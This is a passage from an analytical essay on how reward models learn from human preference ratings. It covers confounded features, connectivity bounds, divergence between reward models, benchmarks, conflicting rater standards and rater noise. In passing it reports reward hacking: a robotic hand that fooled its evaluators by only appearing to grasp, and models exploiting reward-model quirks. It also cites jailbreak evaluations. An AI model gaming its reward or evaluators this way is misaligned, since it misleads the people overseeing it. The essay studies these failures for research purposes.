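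*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise choices can't reveal correlations in what people like, even if raters compare every possible pair, but asking for the best of three can. Suppose that answers A, B and C each beat each of the others half the time. Those ratings fit both a case where A and B appeal to the same people and a case where the appeal of each answer is independent of the others. When raters see all three answers, half will pick C in the first case, but only a third will in the second.

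### Accuracy and length

A small example shows how uncovered pairs leave the standard open. Suppose a reward model can use only two features of an answer:

score = w_a × accuracy + w_l × length

Training sets the two weights, w_a and w_l. In every training pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and raters choose it 88% of the time. The score gap is w_a + w_l in every pair. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the model fits best when the weights add up to 2, and any two weights with that sum fit equally well.

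Now the model has to compare a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one, again one unit apart on each scale. The score gap is w_a − w_l, and the weights that were equally good in training give very different predictions:

| w_a | w_l | Probability of choosing the accurate, longer answer in training pairs | Probability of choosing a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
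| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Allowing negative weights would widen the range further. Fifty million more pairs like the training pairs would show more precisely that the weights add up to 2, but they wouldn't be evidence for any one row of the table over another.

Training still produces one particular set of weights. Developers often discourage extreme values by adding a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which acts as a prior. Among weights that add up to 2, the sum of squares is smallest when both are 1, so the penalty selects the middle row. (It also pulls the total very slightly below 2.) The trained model then gives a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one the same score, although no rater expressed that view.

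Other details of training can act as a prior in the same way. Even without a penalty, ordinary training that starts with both weights at zero would end at 1 and 1, because every step changes the two weights by the same amount. The choice of units also matters. If the developer measures length in units half as large, the longer answer is ahead by 2 units, and the ratings require w_a + 2w_l = 2. The smallest weights that satisfy this are 0.4 and 0.8, and the short, accurate answer now wins only 23% of the time, although the answers and raters haven't changed. In a neural network, how strongly the internal representation responds to length plays the same role as the choice of units, and that comes largely from pretraining.

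So the underdetermination premise holds in the interesting sense, provided the features really do move together in every pair.

### What a hundred deciding pairs settle

Suppose the developer has 50,000 pairs like these and adds 100 in which the accurate answer is one unit shorter. The raters care only about accuracy, so they choose the accurate answer in 88 of the 100. The score gap in the new pairs is w_a − w_l, which must also be about 2. The only weights that fit both kinds of pair are w_a = 2 and w_l = 0.

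Because of sampling error, the 50,000 ordinary pairs determine the sum of the weights only to within about 0.03, and the 100 deciding pairs determine the difference only to within about 0.6, using the usual 95% margin. This puts the weight on length between roughly −0.3 and 0.3, and the probability of choosing the short, accurate answer between 0.80 and 0.93. Before the developer added the deciding pairs, that probability could have been anything from 0.12 to 0.88.

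Deciding pairs make up only 0.2% of the enlarged data. Yang and colleagues restored deciding sentences for English questions at about the same rate, and their networks did no better. The two-feature model already has accuracy and length as separate quantities and needs only one number from the deciding pairs, whereas a network learning grammar also has to learn what a main clause is. A real reward model is somewhere in between, depending on how well pretraining has separated the relevant features.

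Because there are so few deciding pairs, a developer could easily fail to notice that a model gets them wrong. A model that relied entirely on length would agree with the raters on 12 of the 100 deciding pairs instead of 88, which would lower its accuracy over all 50,100 pairs by 0.15 percentage points.

In real ratings, accuracy and length are correlated but don't always go together, so some deciding pairs turn up by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the requirement in terms of causal inference: every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. Nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and separating the effects of strongly correlated ones takes much more data. In the example, if deciding pairs kept appearing at the same rate, a developer would have to buy about 450,000 more ordinary ratings to reach 1,000 deciding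 pairs. A developer who knew what to look for could commission the other 900 directly.

The number of different kinds of deciding pair also matters. Suppose ten features always move together in the ordinary ratings, so that accurate answers are also longer, more confident in tone, more technical, better formatted and so on. Those ratings determine only the sum of the ten weights. Adding pairs in which only length goes the other way determines the weight on length, but only the total of the other nine. Separating all ten features takes at least nine kinds of deciding pair, and more pairs about length can't replace a missing kind about confidence.

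The count grows further if the standard varies with the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal degree of concision differs between summaries and creative writing. With ten confounded features and five types of task, each with its own weights, a developer could need 45 kinds. The choice of raters can matter too. In another of their examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. If users rate only the answers to their own questions, the data may not show how laypeople would judge a technical answer to a specialised question.

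Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting for length can leave a problem with a related feature, in this case how much confidence the answers express. They trained a small Llama language model by reinforcement learning against an existing reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the answers also expressed more confidence, and the language model became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change during training, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. This isn't a direct test of deciding pairs, because the researchers changed the scores, not the ratings.

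### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

The two-feature model is much simpler than a neural network, but Pukdee and colleagues' theory covers both. They show that the average training penalty, for any model that scores answers, can be rewritten as

penalty = constant + Z × E[KL(ω, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))]

Here ω is the probability that raters choose y over y′, and σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) is the model's prediction of it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two and is zero only if they are equal. E averages over pairs in proportion to how often the data set compares them, and Z is a fixed positive number. A pair that never occurs in the data has no weight in the average, so a wrong prediction about it does not increase the average. The guarantee for perfect training therefore covers only pairs like those in the data.

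They also work out what the scores mean in a convenient special case, where the developer draws the winning and losing answers to each prompt independently. Up to the usual constant, the score is then

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ is how often the answer occurs among winners and p₋ is how often it occurs among losers. An answer that is three times as common among winners scores log 3, or about 1.1, whatever the reason for its success.

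When ratings are limited, how well the model learns depends partly on the margin, the true score gap between two answers. If the model's estimate of the gap is off by 1.5, it still ranks the answers correctly when the true gap is 2, but could reverse them when the true gap is 0.5.

The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the pairs that will matter later. Take any two scoring rules, f and g, that the model could learn. Measure how much they disagree about score gaps, first on the compared pairs and then on the pairs of interest. Connectivity is the smallest ratio that any two rules produce:

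λ = min over f, g of (average squared disagreement on compared pairs) / (average squared disagreement on pairs of interest)

In the accuracy-and-length example, "only accuracy counts" and "only length counts" both give a gap of 2 on every training pair, but on reversed pairs their gaps are 2 and −2, so connectivity is 0. If half the pairs of interest are reversed, adding the 100 deciding pairs raises connectivity to about 0.004, and an even mix of ordinary and reversed pairs would raise it to 1. The second value is about 250 times the first because an even mix of 50,100 pairs would contain about 250 times as many deciding pairs.

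Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability:

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true margin of at least k) − D × Comp / (k²λ)

The threshold k can be any positive number, D is a constant, and Comp grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks as ratings accumulate. When λ is 0, the bound gives no guarantee, no matter how many ratings there are. A more flexible model can't raise connectivity, because it only adds rules that might agree on the training pairs and disagree elsewhere. So a neural network that can represent both accuracy and length has this problem at least as badly as the two-feature model, unless its prior helps.

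To try this on real ratings, Pukdee and colleagues took a fixed language model and trained a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF mostly concern safety, while UltraFeedback covers more general instructions. They tested every model on UltraFeedback pairs:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
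|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than both safety data sets despite its smaller margins, and its higher connectivity is a plausible reason. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only four data sets, and PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy. The connectivity estimates also look rough. In theory, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback's own training pairs was 0.0009, possibly because the researchers had to estimate a very large number of dimensions from 10,000 pairs.

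### Designing the missing pairs

The missing-data premise is weaker for reward models than for children. Parents don't plan their conversations to rule out the first-auxiliary rule, but a developer who suspects that a model rewards length can write short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones and pay people to compare them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such targeted interventions over relying on whatever pairs users happen to produce. A developer can also collect more information about each pair. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on raters' choices and the reasons for them. If a rater prefers a long, accurate answer and writes that the other one gets a date wrong, the pair is better evidence for "prefer accuracy" than for "prefer length".

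The usual ways of constructing pairs don't necessarily produce the right ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common method in which a developer generates N answers to a prompt and pairs the best with either the worst or a random other one. A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because answers of middling quality appear in fewer comparisons. With N = 8, an answer of median quality is the best or worst of its group less than 2% of the time. They recommend a larger N when ratings are scarce, and a smaller one when ratings are cheap and generating answers is the main expense. To help a model separate two particular answers, they suggest generating more answers whose quality lies between the two.

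Pairing the best answer with the worst can also increase confounding. Suppose accuracy and length both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and raters judge by accuracy alone. In randomly chosen pairs, the more accurate answer is the shorter one a third of the time. In best-against-worst pairs from groups of eight, that share falls to about 14%. The best-against-worst comparisons are clearer, but fewer of them distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length.

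One possible remedy is to edit an answer so that only a single feature changes, but this makes the two answers dependent on each other. Pukdee and colleagues warn that when such dependence is strong, there may be no set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits the choices exactly. This is a reason to check the fit of a model trained on edited pairs, but not to avoid such pairs, since scores can sometimes still fit them, as they do in the accuracy-and-length example.

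A more serious limit is that developers can only design pairs to exclude a rival rule they have already thought of. Linguists knew which sentences to count because they already had the first-auxiliary rule in mind. Length is a well-known problem, so developers can plan for it, but a feature that nobody has noticed will stay confounded with quality. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with their analysis, which assumes that whoever designs the pairs already knows the target scores. In practice, those scores are what the developer is trying to learn.

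Testing the finished model doesn't necessarily reveal the rival standard either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They propose examining the answers a language model produces after training against the corrected reward, while tracking several features at once, but someone must also choose which features to track. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to confirm success.

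A computer search could help find rival standards without anyone having to name them. Connectivity is defined by the two rules that disagree most on the pairs of interest relative to the compared pairs, so calculating it also identifies two rivals. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues searched for such rules with small neural networks and adjusted the choice of losing answers to raise connectivity. Accuracy improved when poor connectivity was the main obstacle, but not when the true margins were too small. But they knew the correct scores in advance, and they consider practical methods for real data an open problem.

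Such a search also needs a description of the pairs of interest, and a developer can unknowingly leave out the cases that matter. For the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object, a second camera would have let evaluators tell real grasps from apparent ones. But if the pairs of interest had included only images from the first camera, the search would have found no disagreement between the two rules.

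## Whether reward models reach the intended standard as children reach their grammar

Linguists can infer a prior because adults do speak their language. Without a similar success by reward models, the other premises support only the claim that if a reward model learns the intended standard from ratings that don't settle it, a suitable prior helped. That claim could be true even if no reward model ever learned the standard, so it gives no reason to expect that a suitable prior exists. Similarly, every lottery winner held the right ticket, but that is no reason to expect a particular ticket to win.

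Children's success in learning grammar is impressive partly because chance could hardly explain it. Laurence and Margolis cite Karin Stromswold's count of 23 English auxiliaries. These auxiliaries could be strung together in more than 10²² orders, but only 99 combinations are grammatical, and speakers end up agreeing on which ones.

Children in one community arrive at much the same grammar as each other and as the adults around them. Reward models trained on the same ratings might instead learn different standards, or they might all learn the same wrong one.

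### Twenty-five reward models from the same ratings

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on the same ratings agree in *Helping or Herding?* (December 2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and determines which sample of the pretraining text it reads. They then trained each one on the same ratings five times, again varying the seed, to produce 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. In one set of ratings, raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in another they compared a chatbot's replies.

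The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out ratings, which were the same kind as the training ratings but not used in training. For summaries, average accuracy rose from 65.8% at the smallest size to 71.4% at the largest, and the standard deviation at each size was under one percentage point. For the chatbot's replies, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 69.2%, with a similarly small spread.

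The researchers then had the models choose the best of 16 new answers to the same prompt. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time, on both kinds of task and at every size.

Two models that have both learned the standard could easily disagree about which of the 16 answers is best if three are about equally good. (Two models choosing at random would disagree about 94% of the time.) The scores the models gave each other's choices are more informative. Each model naturally scored its own choice highly, but models from other pretrainings scored it much lower than models from the same pretraining did. If the models had disagreed only over near-ties, those from other pretrainings would have scored the choice almost as highly. The gap did not disappear in the larger models, although even the largest was small by today's standards.

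The researchers also used one of the reward models to train another model to write summaries. As that training went on, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its summaries, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak.

Children start with different brains and hear different samples of the same language, yet they converge on similar grammars. These reward models had the advantage of all learning from exactly the same ratings, but they still diverged on new answers.

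### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Newer reward models do better, and researchers have built harder tests for them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. On most of the test, a reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, from the openly available Skywork series, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising the answer that stayed on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

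That series is still well ahead of most others. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) compared about 20 reward models on five tests, including RewardBench 2. One Skywork model averaged 76.9%, and no other model averaged more than 68.5%.

Following a standard that changes with the prompt is harder. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) takes four answers to the same question, each in a different style, and matches each with a prompt that it suits. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing, and the best score for choosing the right answer out of four was 49.27%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the test, because language models wrote the prompts and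 answers and did most of the checking, while people inspected a fifth of the items.

Another approach is to test reward models on the answers they disagree about most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, scored answers to 1,000 prompts with ten reward models. For every two models, they picked the ten pairs of answers the models disagreed about most, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better. Its choice matched the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs. Usually one reward model is right about a pair and the other is wrong, so the models' scores on this test average about 50% by design and aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy.

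Four reward models appear in the results of all three tests:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 (%) | RMGAP, pairs ranked correctly (%) | Disputed pairs on which it agreed with the arbiter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0 | 37.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3 | 49.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7 | 44.1 |

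The model that scored highest on RewardBench 2 came last of the ten in the disputes. An older and larger Skywork model came first, agreeing with the arbiter 91.6% of the time, but it had scored only 75.8% on RewardBench 2.

Length may explain part of this reversal. Luo and colleagues found that some reward models preferred short answers to questions that the researchers thought needed fuller ones. In one case, a user asks what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the arbiter preferred the longer one, but a reader who values brevity might prefer the shorter answer too. The Skywork model may have learned a different standard from the arbiter's rather than failed to learn one.

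Even a perfect score on new prompts wouldn't prove that a model had a helpful prior. A new prompt is not necessarily a deciding pair, and the training ratings may have included many deciding pairs. Yang and colleagues could draw conclusions about their networks' biases because they had removed the deciding sentences from the training text. None of these three tests removes the deciding pairs from the training ratings.

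### When reward models agree

Even if reward models converged, they might converge on a mistake, as happened in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. In the ratings of chatbot replies, about 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones were lists, so raters showed no general preference for lists. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot against each of five separately pretrained reward models, and against a combination of all five. With three of the five, and with the combination, about half of the chatbot's answers became lists.

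Fodor and Crowther thought that children's tendency to extend what they hear in the same directions needed explaining, and so does the similar tendency among reward models. A shared prior is a plausible explanation, although the chatbot's own habits may have contributed. But this prior favours lists, which the ratings gave no reason to reward. Convergence can therefore be evidence of a shared prior without showing that the models have reached the intended standard.

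Combining models removes some errors. When the largest reward models chose among summaries, a still larger reward model scored a single model's choice higher than the original system's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five separately pretrained models raised this to 90%. The 2026 paper *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that averaging suppresses errors that differ between judges, but not errors that all the judges share.

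Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much agreement is worth. They studied language models prompted to compare two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is 0 when the judges' errors are unrelated, so ten judges count as ten, and 1 when they always err on the same pairs, so ten count as one. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 judges, and a unanimous verdict from them is worth little more than one judge's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that when two models are both wrong,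 they are more likely to agree if they are more accurate.

These results come from prompted models, and the correlations could differ for reward models trained on ratings. But reward models usually have more in common than these judges did, because developers often train them on the same public ratings.

### An independent check

Hossain and colleagues needed trusted answers in order to count errors. Linguists can get theirs by asking adult speakers whether a sentence is acceptable. A child mostly hears sentences rather than judgments about them, so the adults' judgments are a separate check on what she has learned. Their authority is also hard to dispute, since it makes little sense to say that all English speakers are wrong about English.

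Reward models are usually checked against held-out ratings, which come from the same raters, under the same instructions, on the same sorts of answers as the training ratings. A high score shows that the model predicts ratings well. If the ratings depart from the intended standard because the raters were biased or couldn't see something important, the check contains the same errors. For example, a reward model fooled by the camera angle in the robotic hand task, as the evaluators were, would still have matched the held-out ratings.

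Eisenstein and colleagues judged the trained models' answers with a larger reward model trained on the same ratings, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those ratings. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which pushing further for a high score made the answers worse than the larger reward model's did. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data can overestimate performance. PaLM 2 isn't the intended standard either, but it was a more independent check because its errors had a partly different source.

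For some questions, an answer key provides a better check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language-model judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it on answers by four models, froze it and used it to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy of the new model's answers, so the new model did not learn to earn undeserved reward. The argument depends on this kind of success, in which the judge remains reliable as the answers change. But the run was short, and answer keys exist mainly for questions where developers don't need a reward model.

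Malik and colleagues avoided using people's preferences to define the right answers in RewardBench 2, because preferences are subjective. For precise instructions, a program checks whether each answer follows them. For factual questions, two language models have to agree on whether an answer is accurate. There are fewer such checks for advice, tone or poetry. A reward model that passes these tests may also score poems well, but the tests can't show whether it does.

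Expert knowledge provides an intermediate check. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) includes a reference answer for every legal question, and the judging models were significantly more accurate when they saw it. Without a reference, the best general language model scored 86.85%. These references still come from human judgement, but they can draw on knowledge that ordinary raters lack.

### Raters with different standards

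So far the comparison has assumed that there is one intended standard to learn. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when there isn't. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater was told to apply.

For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is a plain yes, answer B adds one sentence about stomach problems, and answer C adds a page of warnings. One group, 60% of the raters, values brevity and ranks the answers A, B, C. The other 40% consider a warning essential but dislike long ones, so they rank them B, C, A. The developer collects unlimited ratings on all three pairs, equally often, and trains one reward model on them:

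| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Best-fitting reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |

The model scores B above A, although most raters prefer A. Nobody answered carelessly, and more ratings wouldn't help. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these choices, so the guarantee Pukdee and colleagues proved for perfect training doesn't apply.

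The model scores B above A because every rater prefers B to C. If the developer had never included C, the model would have scored A above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of training always ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule that averages the share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. Here the counts are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. If the data also included a paraphrase of C that raters treated exactly like C, B's count would rise to 0.8 and A's would stay at 0.6.

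B may well be the answer the developer wants. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics object that it rewards blandness. But in this example the compromise resulted from the training formula and the other answers that happened to be in the data, and the developer never chose it.

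The blend can also underweight people who have a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Students who need the grant lose much more than everyone else gains, but a pairwise rating records only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that even with unlimited data, no method can always use such comparisons to recover the ranking of answers by average benefit.

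More information about each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is.

The effect of mixing standards also shows up in real ratings. The HH-RLHF data set has one part in which raters chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each part and a third on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and on how often they agreed with raters about helpfulness:

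| Training ratings | Harmful answer to a jailbreak scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The developer presumably wants a chatbot that is helpful except when helping would do harm. The model trained on both sets of ratings learned this only partly, and still preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreaks.

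The researchers also trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores, which should be wider where the ratings conflict. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range, one such model's rate of preferring harmful answers fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The model had no information about which standard any rater had applied. But the decision to be cautious where standards conflict came from the researchers, not from the ratings, so the researchers in effect supplied part of the prior.

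A child in a bilingual home also encounters two standards, but she can hear who is speaking and learn both languages. A reward model trained on pooled ratings usually has no information about who gave each rating.

### Success on clear cases

Success can be meaningfully defined even when raters disagree. Speakers also disagree about some sentences, so linguists test learners on sentences that speakers judge clearly. A reward model could count as successful if it rates answers correctly wherever careful raters agree, including kinds of answers it never saw in training.

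Raters do seem to agree enough for this. Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a data set in which several people rated each pair of answers. Raters took opposite sides about which answer was better overall on 45.64% of pairs, fewer than half. On harmlessness, they agreed completely on 87.11%, though that may include pairs where nobody saw any difference. However, raters disagree about correctness as well as taste. In another data set, people scored the correctness of single answers from 0 to 4, and their scores differed by at least two points for 41.99% of answers.

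A definition based on clear cases can also allow for questions with several good answers. One part of RewardBench 2 includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and doesn't strongly favour one correct colour over another.

Even unanimous ratings don't guarantee that a reward model will learn the right verdict. For example, a very simple model might be able to score answers only by length. If raters prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the model learns to reward length, and it will then favor the longer answer even in a pair where every rater preferred the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that models using a fixed set of features can reverse a unanimous preference, and report that later work extends it to richer kinds of model. The reversal happens because one set of weights has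 to fit all the comparisons. A large neural network has more freedom to treat a pair as an exception, but developers still have to test whether it does.

The clear cases must also include deciding pairs, such as a short, accurate answer against a long, wrong one, and people would probably agree about many of these. The best model on RewardBench 2 was far more accurate at judging whether answers stayed on topic than whether they followed precise instructions, so the success premise is much closer to true for some parts of the intended standard than for others. Anyone inferring a helpful prior from success would have to do so one part at a time, much as linguists argue about one grammatical rule at a time.

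## How much the ratings say, given their noise and number

A reward model could fail to learn the intended standard even from a data set with every kind of deciding pair, if raters make too many mistakes or give too few ratings. A reward model seems worse off than a child on both counts. Children hear tens of millions of words, most of them in grammatical speech. A reward model typically learns from tens of thousands of ratings, and two people who rate the same pair often disagree.

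### How often raters agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the data behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. This isn't strictly comparable with OpenAI's figures, which measure how often raters agreed with each other.

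Agreement hasn't risen much since. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. Detailed criteria may help, since people using the written rubric for *LegalRewardBench* agreed about 80% of the time, though on a small sample.

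Reported agreement is far higher for some data sets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons collected at Nvidia, each judged by three to five raters. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculates a kappa of only 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier data set in the same series, and 0.27 for another collection.

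Much of the difference probably comes from filtering. For each comparison, Nvidia kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart, which makes any group of raters look more unanimous. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the same steps raised kappa to 0.84, and dropping ties raised it to 0.88.

Filtering out comparisons on which raters disagree may also remove useful data. When accuracy and length favour different answers, raters who weigh them differently will disagree, so the discarded comparisons may include many that would help distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that filtering their ratings generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth keeping.

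### From agreement to information

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

So raters who agree 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time. One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers. A rater who was always right would therefore supply one bit per pair, and a rater who tossed a coin would supply none. In between, the most a label can carry, in bits, is

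information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For raters who agree 73% of the time, this is about 0.36 bits. The same calculation for the figures above gives:

| Ratings | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater | Bits per label, at most | Bits in 50,000 labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training raters | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 | 18,000 |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 | 22,000 |
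| Anthropic, crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 75% | 0.20 | 10,000 |
| Research reports, experts | 71.4% | 83% | 0.34 | 17,000 |
| Legal answers, with a rubric | 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 25,000 |

The Anthropic row is the least certain, because it assumes that the researchers were wrong as often as the crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right only 63% of the time, and 50,000 of their labels would carry about 2,500 bits.

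The table also assumes that raters are equally reliable on every pair. If every rater were instead right on the same 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, two raters would still agree 73% of the time. But the average label would carry 0.46 bits, and 50,000 labels would carry 23,000 bits.

Overlap between labels reduces the total information they carry. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits of information, enough to pick out one of the 362,880 possible orders. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

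### Whether that is enough

Data sets haven't grown much. Bai and colleagues had about 162,000 comparisons in 2022. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on a pool of about 109,000 from public sources and uses 50,000 of them for its first stage of training.

Such data can contain about as much text as a child hears by the age of five, which is 10 to 50 million words. The conversations and answers in HelpSteer3-Preference total roughly 240 million characters, or about 40 million words if it were all English prose (about a fifth of the comparisons involve code and another fifth involve other languages). But nearly every sentence a child hears is an example of correct grammar, while a pair of answers provides no evidence about quality until someone chooses between them, and this data set has only about one choice for every thousand words.

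Even so, 10,000 bits could be plenty. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that a speaker stores about 12.5 million bits of knowledge about a language, of which syntax takes about 700. Most of the rest is word meanings. The intended standard could well take more bits than syntax, since it covers medicine, law and poetry, but pretraining has already supplied some of what a reward model needs. The number of labels alone therefore doesn't show that the data are poor.

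Which pairs the raters compare matters more than how noisy their ratings are. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters follow "prefer accuracy" or "prefer length", and has some pairs in which the more accurate answer is the shorter one. If raters choose the answer their rule favours 84% of the time, each vote for the accurate answer multiplies the odds in favour of the accuracy rule by about 5, and each vote for the longer answer divides them by about 5. Starting from even odds, a lead of four votes makes the odds more than 700 to 1, and building that lead takes six labels on average. If raters follow their rule only 75% of the time, a similar result takes about twelve labels. But if accuracy and length favoured the same answer in every pair, no number of labels would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

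### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The calculation so far assumes independent errors, which can be checked using data from Stiennon and colleagues. Their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. If the researchers were equally reliable, and everyone's errors were independent, the majority of three raters should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The observed figure was 77%, compared with 72% for a single rater. This is good evidence that many of the errors were random, although the comparison can't detect mistakes that the raters shared with the researchers.

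Asking the same person twice is another way to isolate random error, because someone with a consistent but mistaken standard would make the same choice both times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency in each rater's own choices.

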